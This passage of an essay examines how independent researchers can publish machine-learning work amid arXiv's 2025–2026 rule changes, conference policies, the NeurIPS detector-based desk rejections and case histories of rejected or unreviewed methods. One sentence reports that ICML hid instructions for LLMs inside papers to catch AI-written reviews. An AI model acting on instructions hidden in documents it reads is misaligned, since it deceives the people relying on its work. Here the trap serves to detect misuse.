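The paper then goes to the moderators, about 300 volunteers according to Physics Today (2026). Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, recalled spending about 30 seconds on each paper as a moderator. arXiv's rules nonetheless let moderators decline work that lacks originality, novelty or significance, whereas TMLR doesn't let its reviewers reject a paper for lack of novelty.

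Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, described its filter to Singh (2025) as "career review" more than peer review. An experienced moderator could usually tell at a glance whether an author knew the field's literature and methods. Ginsparg said that LLMs have spoiled this, because the abstract and individual paragraphs of a worthless paper now look reasonable, and the gaps appear only when someone follows the argument. This quick check presumably always worked against outsiders, whose papers lacked the usual signs of training. Outsiders can now use an LLM to supply those signs, but moderators have less reason to trust them.

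### Five rule changes in a year

In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring surveys and position papers to pass peer review and be accepted at a journal or conference before submission (*Attention Authors*, 2025). arXiv described this as a change in moderation practice, not policy. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) argue in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* that it is in effect a policy change.

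The second change, Jones (2026) reports, is that since 21 January 2026 first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their own field. Before then, most of them needed only an email address from a university or research institute. Ginsparg had seen how easily people could learn this workaround. On a hike, his son asked an LLM how to publicise a new theory of the universe, and in under five minutes it produced a professional-looking paper, directions to arXiv and advice to register with an institutional address. Wijers told a reporter, in remarks reproduced by Library Learning Space (2026), that the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

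*Math Endorsement*, an arXiv help page, describes an exception for mathematics, where an author can get automatic endorsement if they have both an institutional address and a claim to an arXiv paper that a co-author submitted. An independent researcher can't qualify this way, however many papers they have co-written. The doctoral student with the new training method can no longer rely on her university address, but her adviser can endorse her in a few minutes.

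Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has required a full English version of every paper. Wijers told Physics Today that moderators can't judge papers in languages they can't read. Only about 1% of submissions were not in English, but the announcement drew more than 45 objections, many from French mathematicians. On a personal blog, Idrissi called the rule "effectively a soft ban" on scientific publishing in other languages. arXiv accepts machine translations that are faithful to the original, according to Slator, a translation industry news site. The rule makes little difference in machine learning, where the main conferences already work in English.

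In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit LLM output without checking it. Moderators need incontrovertible evidence, such as an invented reference or a leftover chatbot instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to techyes, a moderator documents the problem, the head of the subject section confirms it, and the authors can appeal. arXiv first said that after the ban, authors would have to get every paper through peer review before posting it. By July, its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, was telling CERN Courier (2026) that only some authors would face this requirement, depending on the offence, and that three peer-reviewed papers would typically end it. At a 27% acceptance rate, getting three papers into the big conferences takes about eleven submissions on average.

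Times Higher Education reported that integrity researchers welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it widely. An estimate by Zhao and colleagues, that arXiv papers from a single month contained over 3,300 invented references, supports their doubt. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, so if each affected paper had two invented references and three authors, full enforcement would suspend about 5,000 people a month. The ban would probably affect newcomers most, since papers with invented references come disproportionately from small teams and less experienced authors.

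The fifth change, from 1 October 2026, is a limit of two new submissions per calendar month across all subject areas. Authors may also have at most three active submissions at once. 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains that a paper counts against the submitter's limit but not the co-authors'. Rejected papers count too, but papers that the submitter deletes before their announcement do not, and there is no exception for conference deadlines. arXiv limits revised versions separately, to one a week after the fifth.

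Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Thomas Dietterich, the current chair of the editorial council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time with low-quality papers, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks.

Avasthi objects that if a few authors cause the problem, arXiv should restrict those authors. Paper mills, businesses that produce fake research, can get around the limit by rotating submitters, and telescoper (2026), a blogger on astronomy, expects large collaborations to do the same. People with a backlog, such as a student posting thesis chapters, can't avoid the limit. Avasthi also argues that counting rejected papers pushes authors to hold back unusual work. Avasthi would rather give priority to submissions that link their claims to data, code and a record of how the authors used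 AI, and have software check them.

These are good objections, but few apply to an outsider with one paper. A sole author can't rotate submitters, but rarely finishes three papers in a month. They also benefit if the limit shortens the queue.

### What the changes did

Ginsparg told Singh that arXiv's rejection rate had long been low and stable but had climbed sharply since 2023, and that most of the extra bad papers came from new submitters. Sigurðsson said in July 2026 that rejections were still rising and that the number of papers held for a closer look was rising faster. A first-time author therefore faces more suspicion than in 2022. It is impossible to say how much of the increase consists of good papers, because arXiv keeps the records private. Elazar and Antoniak asked for submission data and did not get it.

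The first four changes did not stop submissions from growing. arXiv received about 26,000 papers in September 2025, a quarter more than a year earlier, and 40,363 in September 2026, an increase of 55%. LLMs improved a great deal during that year, so submissions might have grown faster without the new rules.

The monthly limit may have had a small effect. Daily submissions rose 1% in October and would have risen nearly 4% at the previous year's pace, though submissions also vary with the academic calendar.

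Only the rule on surveys has had a proper outside test. Elazar and Antoniak used an LLM to sort arXiv papers into surveys (including position papers) and ordinary research papers, based on titles and abstracts. They then ran Pangram's AI-text detector on 100 papers from each month. In 2025 it flagged 43.3% of the surveys in computer science and 23.3% of the research papers. But research papers are about twelve times as common, so they estimated almost six times as many LLM-generated research papers (26,801) as LLM-generated surveys (4,783). The research paper estimate doesn't quite match the percentage, as 23.3% of the 141,000 research papers they count would be nearly 33,000, but the ratio is about six either way.

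Elazar and Antoniak conclude that arXiv's rule on surveys makes little sense as a way of saving moderators' time. This doesn't quite follow, because arXiv exists to post research papers and can't refuse them all. The relevant measure is how many human-written papers it turns away for each LLM-generated one. By their own percentages, refusing surveys turns away about 1.3 human-written surveys for each LLM-generated one, while refusing research papers would turn away about 3.3 human-written papers. The rule therefore targets LLM-generated papers reasonably well, but it can exclude only about 15% of them.

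Those counts probably also overstate the number of papers written entirely by an LLM. When Elazar and Antoniak ran the detector on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9% of them. Many of the other authors may have used an LLM only for the abstract.

The rule affects some fields much more than others. Surveys and position papers made up 5.7% of the machine-learning papers in their sample and 49.2% of those in Computers and Society, the category for work on how computing affects people. An outsider with a new training method can ignore the rule, but one with an argument about where the field is going wrong now needs peer review before arXiv will post it.

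### An author with no institution and no contacts

A retired engineer with a result in machine learning may have no university address or contacts in the field. arXiv advises people who need an endorser to look up recent papers on related work and click a link under the abstract that shows which authors can endorse. The engineer can then write to a few of them, but arXiv warns against emailing large numbers of people or asking the same person repeatedly.

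Monperrus, a software researcher who receives many requests for arXiv endorsements, has published the conditions for granting one. Applicants must have a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity and send a complete draft, which Monperrus skims and then runs through an automated AI review. These terms are generous for a busy stranger, since they require no degree, job or introduction. But an LLM's review can affect whether the paper reaches arXiv, and LLM reviewers mark down cautious writing. Nobody appears to have counted how many such requests succeed.

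arXiv's staff don't help with the search. In January 2026 an independent researcher who had disclosed a disability asked for an accommodation, and published the correspondence as *Open Letter*. arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that it keeps no list of endorsers beyond what its site shows. The exchange ended five days before the stricter rule took effect, so people without an institution already had this problem. The researcher argues that the refusal broke American disability law, which covered arXiv because Cornell University ran it with federal funding. arXiv became an independent nonprofit on 1 July 2026, which may weaken that argument for future cases.

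The letter also proposed letting unendorsed authors submit provisionally, with arXiv staff deciding whether to release the paper. This would be fairer to people with no contacts, but it would shift work from endorsers to staff and volunteers who already can't keep up, and anyone could add chatbot-written papers to their queue.

A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, mindcrime, found the January rule distressing for independent researchers but thought it was probably worth it.

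If a moderator declines the engineer's paper, the engineer can appeal once, and the decision on that appeal is final. arXiv may require acceptance by a conventional journal before it considers the appeal, and it can still decline the paper after that. An appeal on those terms is little use to someone who chose arXiv because journals were slow or hostile.

Posting work outside arXiv and the conferences is easier. Zenodo, a general repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, takes uploads from anyone with an account and gives each a date and a permanent identifier. The *Open Letter* is on Zenodo. An upload there establishes who had an idea first, but machine-learning researchers don't browse Zenodo for new work as they do arXiv. A blog has the same drawback unless the author already has readers.

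Submitting to TMLR through OpenReview takes longer, but the engineer needs no endorser and can get reviews as well as a public paper. The engineer's name stays hidden until the decision. OpenReview checks new accounts without an institutional address by hand, which can take two weeks, so it's wise to register early.

### What the conferences require

Conferences don't require anyone to vouch for an author, but they limit the number of papers, as ICLR does for newcomers, or require something in return for reviewing them. ICML requires only qualified authors to review, which presumably exempts most newcomers. In 2026 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence charged $100 per submission, but waived the fee for papers whose authors had no other paper there. These rules mostly affect prolific authors, and an outsider with a single paper can meet them all.

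Conferences also reject papers for breaking rules unrelated to their quality. AAAI rejected 141 submissions to its 2026 meeting because they overlapped too much with other papers under review. ICML rejected nearly 500 papers after using hidden instructions for LLMs to catch AI-written reviews. Authors who aren't reviewing face no risk from these traps. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes the researcher Atito, who thinks they put too much blage on reviewers and don't address the larger problems of peer review.

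The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules more radically, in an experiment that its programme committee (2026) explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The committee says it changed the rules because AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it.

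The video seems a good test for an outsider who really did the work. It takes an afternoon, and formal prose matters less in it than on the page. Showing authors' names to reviewers is worse for outsiders. In the WSDM trial, reviewers who could see the names favoured famous authors, and STOC submissions are not anonymous. Rejections there are also visible to everyone. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years, despite a limit of five papers and the prospect of public embarrassment.

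### The NeurIPS detector rejections

NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of the 969 submissions to its position paper track without review, mostly on the evidence of Pangram's detector. The track's rules required people to write the papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The chairs argued that when authors submit AI-generated text, reviewers have to do the checking that the authors may have skipped.

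The detector divides a paper into passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags passages above 75%, and the paper's score is the share of passages flagged, not the probability that the paper is AI-written. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%, up from 8.2% the year before. The chairs worried that a little AI text could get a whole passage flagged, so they repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words. They then sorted the papers as follows.

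| Score | Other condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | none | 77 | rejected |
| 80% or more | an author had several solo papers in the track, or another rejected paper | 79 | rejected |
| 50% or more | authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | rejected |
| 80% to 90% | none | 123 | rejected unless the authors could show their own work |

Authors in the last group had to supply an online version history with a draft from before they used AI, and show that the AI had added no new substance.

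The dispute is about false positives. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026) gives Pangram's own estimate of the rate as about one in 10,000. At the chairs' more cautious figure of one in 1,000, the detector would wrongly flag one paper in a track of this size. The chairs also tested 159 papers that another conference had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none scored as high as 50%. That sample is too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 2%, or 18 papers here. Even at that rate, about nine in ten of the rejected papers would contain a great deal of AI-generated text.

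One rejected researcher called the detector uncalibrated and ran it on the track chairs' papers, which scored between 24% and 69%, according to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*. The scores are embarrassing but don't prove much, because the chairs may have used AI in those papers, which other venues allow. None reached 80%, though a score of 69% could have meant rejection for an author who declared no AI use.

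A more serious doubt is whether the detector can distinguish permitted editing from forbidden writing. The chairs had an LLM edit ten human-written passages in various ways, including heavy copy-editing and translation into another language and back, and the detector flagged none of the results. With only ten passages, though, the true rate of false flags for any one kind of editing could be as high as one in four. An author who drafts in Portuguese and has an LLM translate everything uses the same method on every page, so if the detector wrongly flags one passage, it may wrongly flag most of them.

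Two of the conditions are also harder on outsiders. People without collaborators write alone, and someone who submitted two solo papers, one scoring 85%, could not appeal, while a team with one paper at that score could. Outsiders may also be less likely to write in an online editor that saves every version, though the chairs said they would consider equivalent evidence. The safest course for such an author is to declare any AI use and keep dated drafts. A paper scoring between 50% and 80% with an honest declaration was not rejected on its score.

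### What an outsider needs for each

| Route | Needed to submit | What the author gets |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | an endorsement, and peer review first for a computer-science survey or position paper | a public paper within days, no comments |
| ICLR 2027 | an anonymous paper, and only one from a newcomer | about four public reviews after six weeks |
| NeurIPS 2026 position papers | mostly human prose and a declaration of AI use | reviews, if the detector's score is low enough |
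| STOC 2027 | a signed public paper and a video | reviews from people who may know the author's name |
| Zenodo | an account | a dated public record, few readers |

arXiv starts by checking the person, and the conferences start by checking the paper. For someone with colleagues in the field, an endorsement takes minutes and peer review takes months, so arXiv is by far the easier route. For the retired engineer it can be the harder one. ICLR will find four researchers to read the paper without asking who wrote it, but arXiv won't post the same PDF until one established author agrees to vouch for it.

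The engineer could therefore reverse the usual order by putting a dated copy on Zenodo, submitting to ICLR or TMLR, and asking for an arXiv endorsement once the reviews are public. Good reviews would give a stranger a reason to agree. This would delay the arXiv preprint by a few months, but few people would have noticed an unknown author's preprint in that time.

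## Case histories: rejected papers, unreviewed successes and failures

Some of the most widely used methods in machine learning spread without a conference's approval, a few of them after reviewers had rejected them. Such cases show that this can happen but not how often, because people retell the stories of rejected papers that became famous, while good work that nobody noticed leaves no record.

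### Rejected, then widely used

Word2vec turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Tomas Mikolov developed it at Google. In the TU Delft interview *Uncovering the pioneering journey of Word2Vec and the state of AI science*, Mikolov recalls that Yoshua Bengio, who was organising the first ICLR, asked him in mid-December 2012 for a paper. It was about the curious finding that if you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word is "queen". Mikolov wrote the paper over the Christmas holidays, by his own account not very well. One reviewer complained that the model ignored word order, another wanted more citations of other people's work, and ICLR rejected the paper.

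ICLR 2013 accepted 23 of its 67 submissions (34%), sent 32 to its workshop and rejected 12 outright, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview*. Mikolov remembers an acceptance rate of about 70%, which would make the rejection of the word2vec paper look absurd. That paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013), became a workshop poster, a milder verdict than the story usually suggests, though Mikolov doesn't count a workshop as a publication.

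Later in 2013, NeurIPS accepted a follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, which sped up the training and added vectors for phrases. In one of the public reviews on its NeurIPS page, the reviewer calls it "a good paper". Mikolov and his coauthors concede in the abstract that word vectors are indifferent to word order, which was the ICLR reviewer's point. The paper won NeurIPS's Test of Time award in 2023, when it had more than 40,000 citations, according to CIIRC, the Czech institute where Mikolov now works.

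According to Mikolov, word2vec became popular because its code was released. For six months after the preprint went online, hardly anyone noticed it, although it came from Google. The company regarded the code as a competitive advantage and at first refused to release it. When it did so around August 2013, interest rose sharply because people could now train vectors on their own text and see whether the analogies worked.

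Mikolov also thinks reviewers favor complexity. He says that, given two papers with similar ideas, a poor reviewer picks the one with a dozen unnecessary tweaks because it seems to have taken more work. Outsiders make a similar complaint about formalism. But the objections Mikolov reports from ICLR were about word order and citations, so his theory is a guess, though a well-informed one, by a disappointed author.

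Knowledge distillation, the next case, trains a small neural network to imitate a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed an earlier idea of Caruana's into the form people use today. An ordinary training label tells the small network only that a picture shows a dog. The large network supplies probabilities. In the example from Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, these are 30% for a dog, 20% for a cat, 5% for a cow and 0.5% for a car, so the small network also learns that dogs look more like cats than like cars. To bring out the unlikely answers, the method computes the probabilities from the network's raw scores $z_i$ with a "temperature" $T$:

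$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At the usual setting of $T=1$, the dog is 60 times as probable as the car. At $T=2$ the ratio drops to $\sqrt{60}$, or about 8, and the car counts for more in training.

NeurIPS rejected "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" in 2014. Jeff Dean, who co-wrote it, said in December 2025 that the reviewers had considered it "unlikely to have significant impact", according to Blockchain.News' *AI Model Distillation* (2025). That year's review form made reviewers choose between potential for major impact and little likelihood of any, so they may have just selected the second option. The researchers presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop, posted a preprint in March 2015 and never published it anywhere else. By 2025 it had more than 25,000 citations, and Google, OpenAI and Amazon were selling distillation as a service. It is probably the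 highly cited rejected paper that Cortes and Lawrence found in their follow-up of the 2014 conference.

The reviewers' forecast was badly wrong, but much of the evidence against it came later. Distillation became important when models grew so large that they were expensive to run. Google's 2018 language model BERT was too big for many uses, and a year later other developers distilled a smaller version. Quanta Magazine reports that Oriol Vinyals, discouraged by the rejection, turned to other topics.

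The reviews of Mamba are public. Most language models are Transformers, which compare every word with every other, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, proposed a model that reads in order and updates a memory of fixed size, so that the work grows only in proportion to the length. They submitted it to ICLR 2024 and posted the preprint on 1 December 2023, while it was under review. river, in *The Rejection of The Mamba Paper at ICLR 2024*, a forum post, summarises the objections:

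- The paper had no comparison with H3, an earlier model that had inspired it.
- It had no results on Long Range Arena, the standard test for long sequences.
- Its evidence on language was mostly perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with few practical tasks such as summarising long documents.
- It reported speed but not memory use.

Mamba's four reviewers gave it scores of 8, 8, 6 and 3. Gu and Dao compared it with H3 during the review period, and Mamba performed better, but the area chair still sided with the reviewer who gave the 3. One low score outweighed three favourable ones, which fits the pattern Jung and colleagues found at ICLR.

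Asking for the H3 comparison was reasonable, and such requests improve papers. Insisting on Long Range Arena is harder to defend, since the paper already had results on much longer sequences, and many researchers said so at the time. The consequences were small. The new Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper that summer and gave it an outstanding paper award, and a successor, Mamba-2, got into ICML 2024. ICLR's website now lists work on Mamba, including *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* by Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba’s Training Dynamics* by Shandirasegaran, Li and colleagues (2026).

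*Position* (2025), the paper that proposes a conference track for refutations, mentions that ICLR 2015 initially rejected Adam, the training method with the faulty proof, then reversed the decision. ICLR 2021 rejected a version of the optimiser Shampoo that later won a competition for training algorithms. NeurIPS 2024 rejected a paper that then won a best paper award at ICLR 2025. Its senior author said the key contributions had not changed significantly in between.

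Noisy reviewing would produce a long list of famous rejections even if reviewers had nothing against new ideas. At NeurIPS, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. If later-famous papers fare the same way, about half of them will be rejected on their first submission. The stories are also poor evidence about outsiders, because Mikolov, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean were at Google, and Gu and Dao were at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton. They could wait for the next conference, and people eventually read their preprints.

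### Blog posts and a Reddit thread

Some people who skipped review were further from the centre of the field. Jianlin Su worked for Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, and kept a blog in Chinese on mathematics and machine learning. In March 2021 Su published a post there about how a Transformer keeps track of word order. Because it looks at all the words at once, something has to mark their positions. Su's answer was to rotate each word's vectors by an angle proportional to the word's position. A Transformer compares two words by multiplying a vector $q$ from one with a vector $k$ from the other. If the words stand at positions $m$ and $n$, and $R_\alpha$ is a rotation by the angle $\alpha$, then

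$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

so the result depends only on how far apart the words are, which is usually what matters in language.

In April 2021, Su and colleagues posted a preprint, *RoFormer*, that introduced rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. Anyone who knows how rotations combine can check in one line that the dot product of a rotated query and key depends only on the tokens' relative position. That doesn't show that the method makes a better language model, but this was easy to test too. At about the time the preprint appeared, EleutherAI, a collective of mostly volunteer researchers, published its own experiments, in which the method did as well as or better than the alternatives in every architecture the group had tried. EleutherAI used it in GPT-J that summer, and Meta used it in LLaMA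 in 2023. *Neurocomputing* published *RoFormer* in 2024, when rotary embeddings were already standard.

LLaMA was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and broke down on longer ones. In June 2023 a hobbyist called kaiokendev and a team at Meta independently found that it handled longer texts better after a little more training with the token positions scaled down to fit the original range. On 29 June a user called bloc97 on the Reddit forum LocalLLaMA posted an improved method that needed no further training.

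Su's method uses many rotations at different speeds. With vectors of length $d$, the speeds are $\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}$ for $i$ from 0 to $d/2-1$, with $b = 10{,}000$. To handle texts $s$ times as long, bloc97 replaced $b$ with

$$b' = b\cdot s^{\,d/(d-2)}$$

The fastest rotation, which separates neighbouring words, keeps its speed because $\theta_0 = 1$ whatever the base. The slowest becomes exactly $s$ times slower, so it turns no further over the longer text than before. For LLaMA's smallest model ($d = 128$) and texts four times as long, the base goes from 10,000 to about 40,900. Only one constant has to change, and the post included code, so readers with a graphics card could check whether the model still wrote sense after 8,000 tokens.

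The author, Bowen Peng, then worked with two others and Jeffrey Quesnelle, who had posted another refinement on the same forum. Their paper, *YaRN*, appeared on arXiv at the end of August 2023. ICLR 2024 accepted it but rejected Mamba. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later used YaRN so that its models could handle longer texts.

Keller Jordan's Muon is an optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights at each step of training. Jordan and several collaborators described it in a blog post in December 2024. Jordan didn't write a paper, reasoning that good-looking results in a paper are little evidence that an optimiser works. They complain in the post that researchers have published many optimisers that supposedly beat Adam but that nobody adopted. Often the baseline was weak because the inventors had tuned their own method carefully and Adam carelessly. Many of those optimisers appeared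 in papers that had passed peer review.

Jordan's alternative was a public race to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on fixed hardware. Every record comes with its code and logs, and rivals have reason to tune the old methods as well as they can. Muon improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. In a larger test, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached the level of GPT-2 in 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 hours with the standard version of Adam. These models were still small by industry standards, but in February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon, with some adjustments, needed about half as much computation as Adam at larger scale. That July it released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, trained with a variant of Muon.

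Su had a research job and Jordan had already published at ICLR, so neither was fully an outsider. Peng comes closest, since readers of the Reddit post knew only a pseudonym. In all three cases the change was small, a short program could test it, and the result was a number people already cared about. An outsider with such a trick has a decent chance of getting attention without any endorsement. This route would help much less with a long proof, or an argument that the field is asking the wrong question, because a reader can't test either in an afternoon.

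Nobody knows how often working tricks are overlooked, even when readers can run them. Forums like LocalLLaMA get many posts claiming improvements, but nobody has sampled the ones that got no replies to see how many work.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its referees

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 and posted the preprint two days later. The market reacted before the paper had been peer reviewed. Nvidia, whose chips run most leading AI models, lost more stock value in a day than any company in history, according to Quanta Magazine. The model's weights were public, so anyone with enough hardware could check its scores. The preprint's main claim was that a model can learn to reason step by step from rewards for correct answers alone. Within days, Jiayi Pan at Berkeley reported the same effect in a small model that learned a number puzzle, at a cost of about $30.

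DeepSeek then submitted the work to *Nature*, which published it on 17 September 2025 after review by eight experts. According to the journal's own coverage, the referees objected to descriptions that made the model sound human and asked for more information about its training data and safety. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation comparing R1 with rival models. To address the concern that R1 had seen test questions during training, it explained how it had filtered the data. It also added results on tests published after the model's release. Responding to the accusation that it had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, DeepSeek told the referees that it had not copied those models' reasoning, but acknowledged that R1's underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-written text.

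These additions concern things that outsiders could not have found by running the model. Replication had already shown that the method worked, and the company disclosed what had gone into it in response to review. The main result did not change, and the field had been building on it for eight months. The referees had to take some of the answers on trust because they were not going to repeat the training, which by DeepSeek's figures cost $294,000 for R1 on top of about $6 million for the base model.

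### A preprint that MIT disowned

In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The preprint described a company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in randomly timed waves. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the work, newspapers covered it, and the student submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

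According to *The Wall Street Journal*, a computer scientist with experience in materials science questioned the two professors in January 2025 about how the tool worked and about a laboratory whose gains nobody else seemed to have heard of. The professors alerted MIT, which carried out a confidential review. On 16 May the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to withdraw the preprint and said that the student was no longer at MIT. It didn't disclose its findings, citing privacy law.

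The preprint's weak point was its data, which came from an unnamed company, so nobody could rerun the analysis. Its methods were the ones economists expect, which may have made readers less likely to ask whether the trial had taken place. The paper was already with a journal, but an unsolicited question from someone in another field exposed the problem first. Peer review might not have caught it, since referees seldom see raw data. Posting the preprint did at least expose the claims to someone who knew about materials laboratories, whom an economics journal might not have thought to ask.

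### An AI-written paper at an ICLR workshop

In March 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that a paper generated entirely by its AI Scientist system had passed peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. The system had chosen the hypothesis, run the experiments and written the text. ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers, and one received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance. The company withdrew it before publication, as promised.

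The result is less impressive than it sounds. Sakana's staff chose the three papers from a larger number that the system produced. The company estimates that workshops accept 60–70% of submissions, so about two of three average papers would be accepted, but only one of these was. The company judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. It also found citation errors, including one that credited a famous type of neural network to the wrong people.

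The case is more worrying as a test of the reviewers. They had been warned that some papers were machine-written, and they still let through one with an obvious misattribution. This fits the evidence that reviewers rarely check references. However, workshops are meant for unfinished work and their reviewers spend less time on each paper, so the case is weak evidence about the main conferences. It also dates from early 2025, and AI systems have become far better at research since.

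### A proof that a computer checked

Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers the schoolbook way takes about $n^3$ steps. Over decades, mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

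No journal or conference had reviewed either result. Outside researchers re-proved the October method themselves, whereas a referee normally only has to follow the argument and look for gaps. For the November result, OpenAI stated and proved the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. All of this took less than two months, while even ICLR needs twelve weeks to reach a decision.

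With Lean, people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what the authors say it means. If a definition is missing a condition, a proof could be valid but its conclusion uninteresting. But a definition is much shorter than a proof, so an expert can check it quickly. Lean also rejects any proof that depends on an unstated assumption, the kind of gap that turned up in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

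Experts set aside other work to examine the result because it came from OpenAI, an established lab, and concerned a famous problem. Lean is the closest thing an unknown author has to an impartial referee, because it checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how awkward the accompanying English is. But someone with a verified proof of an obscure result would still need to find a reader interested enough to open the file.
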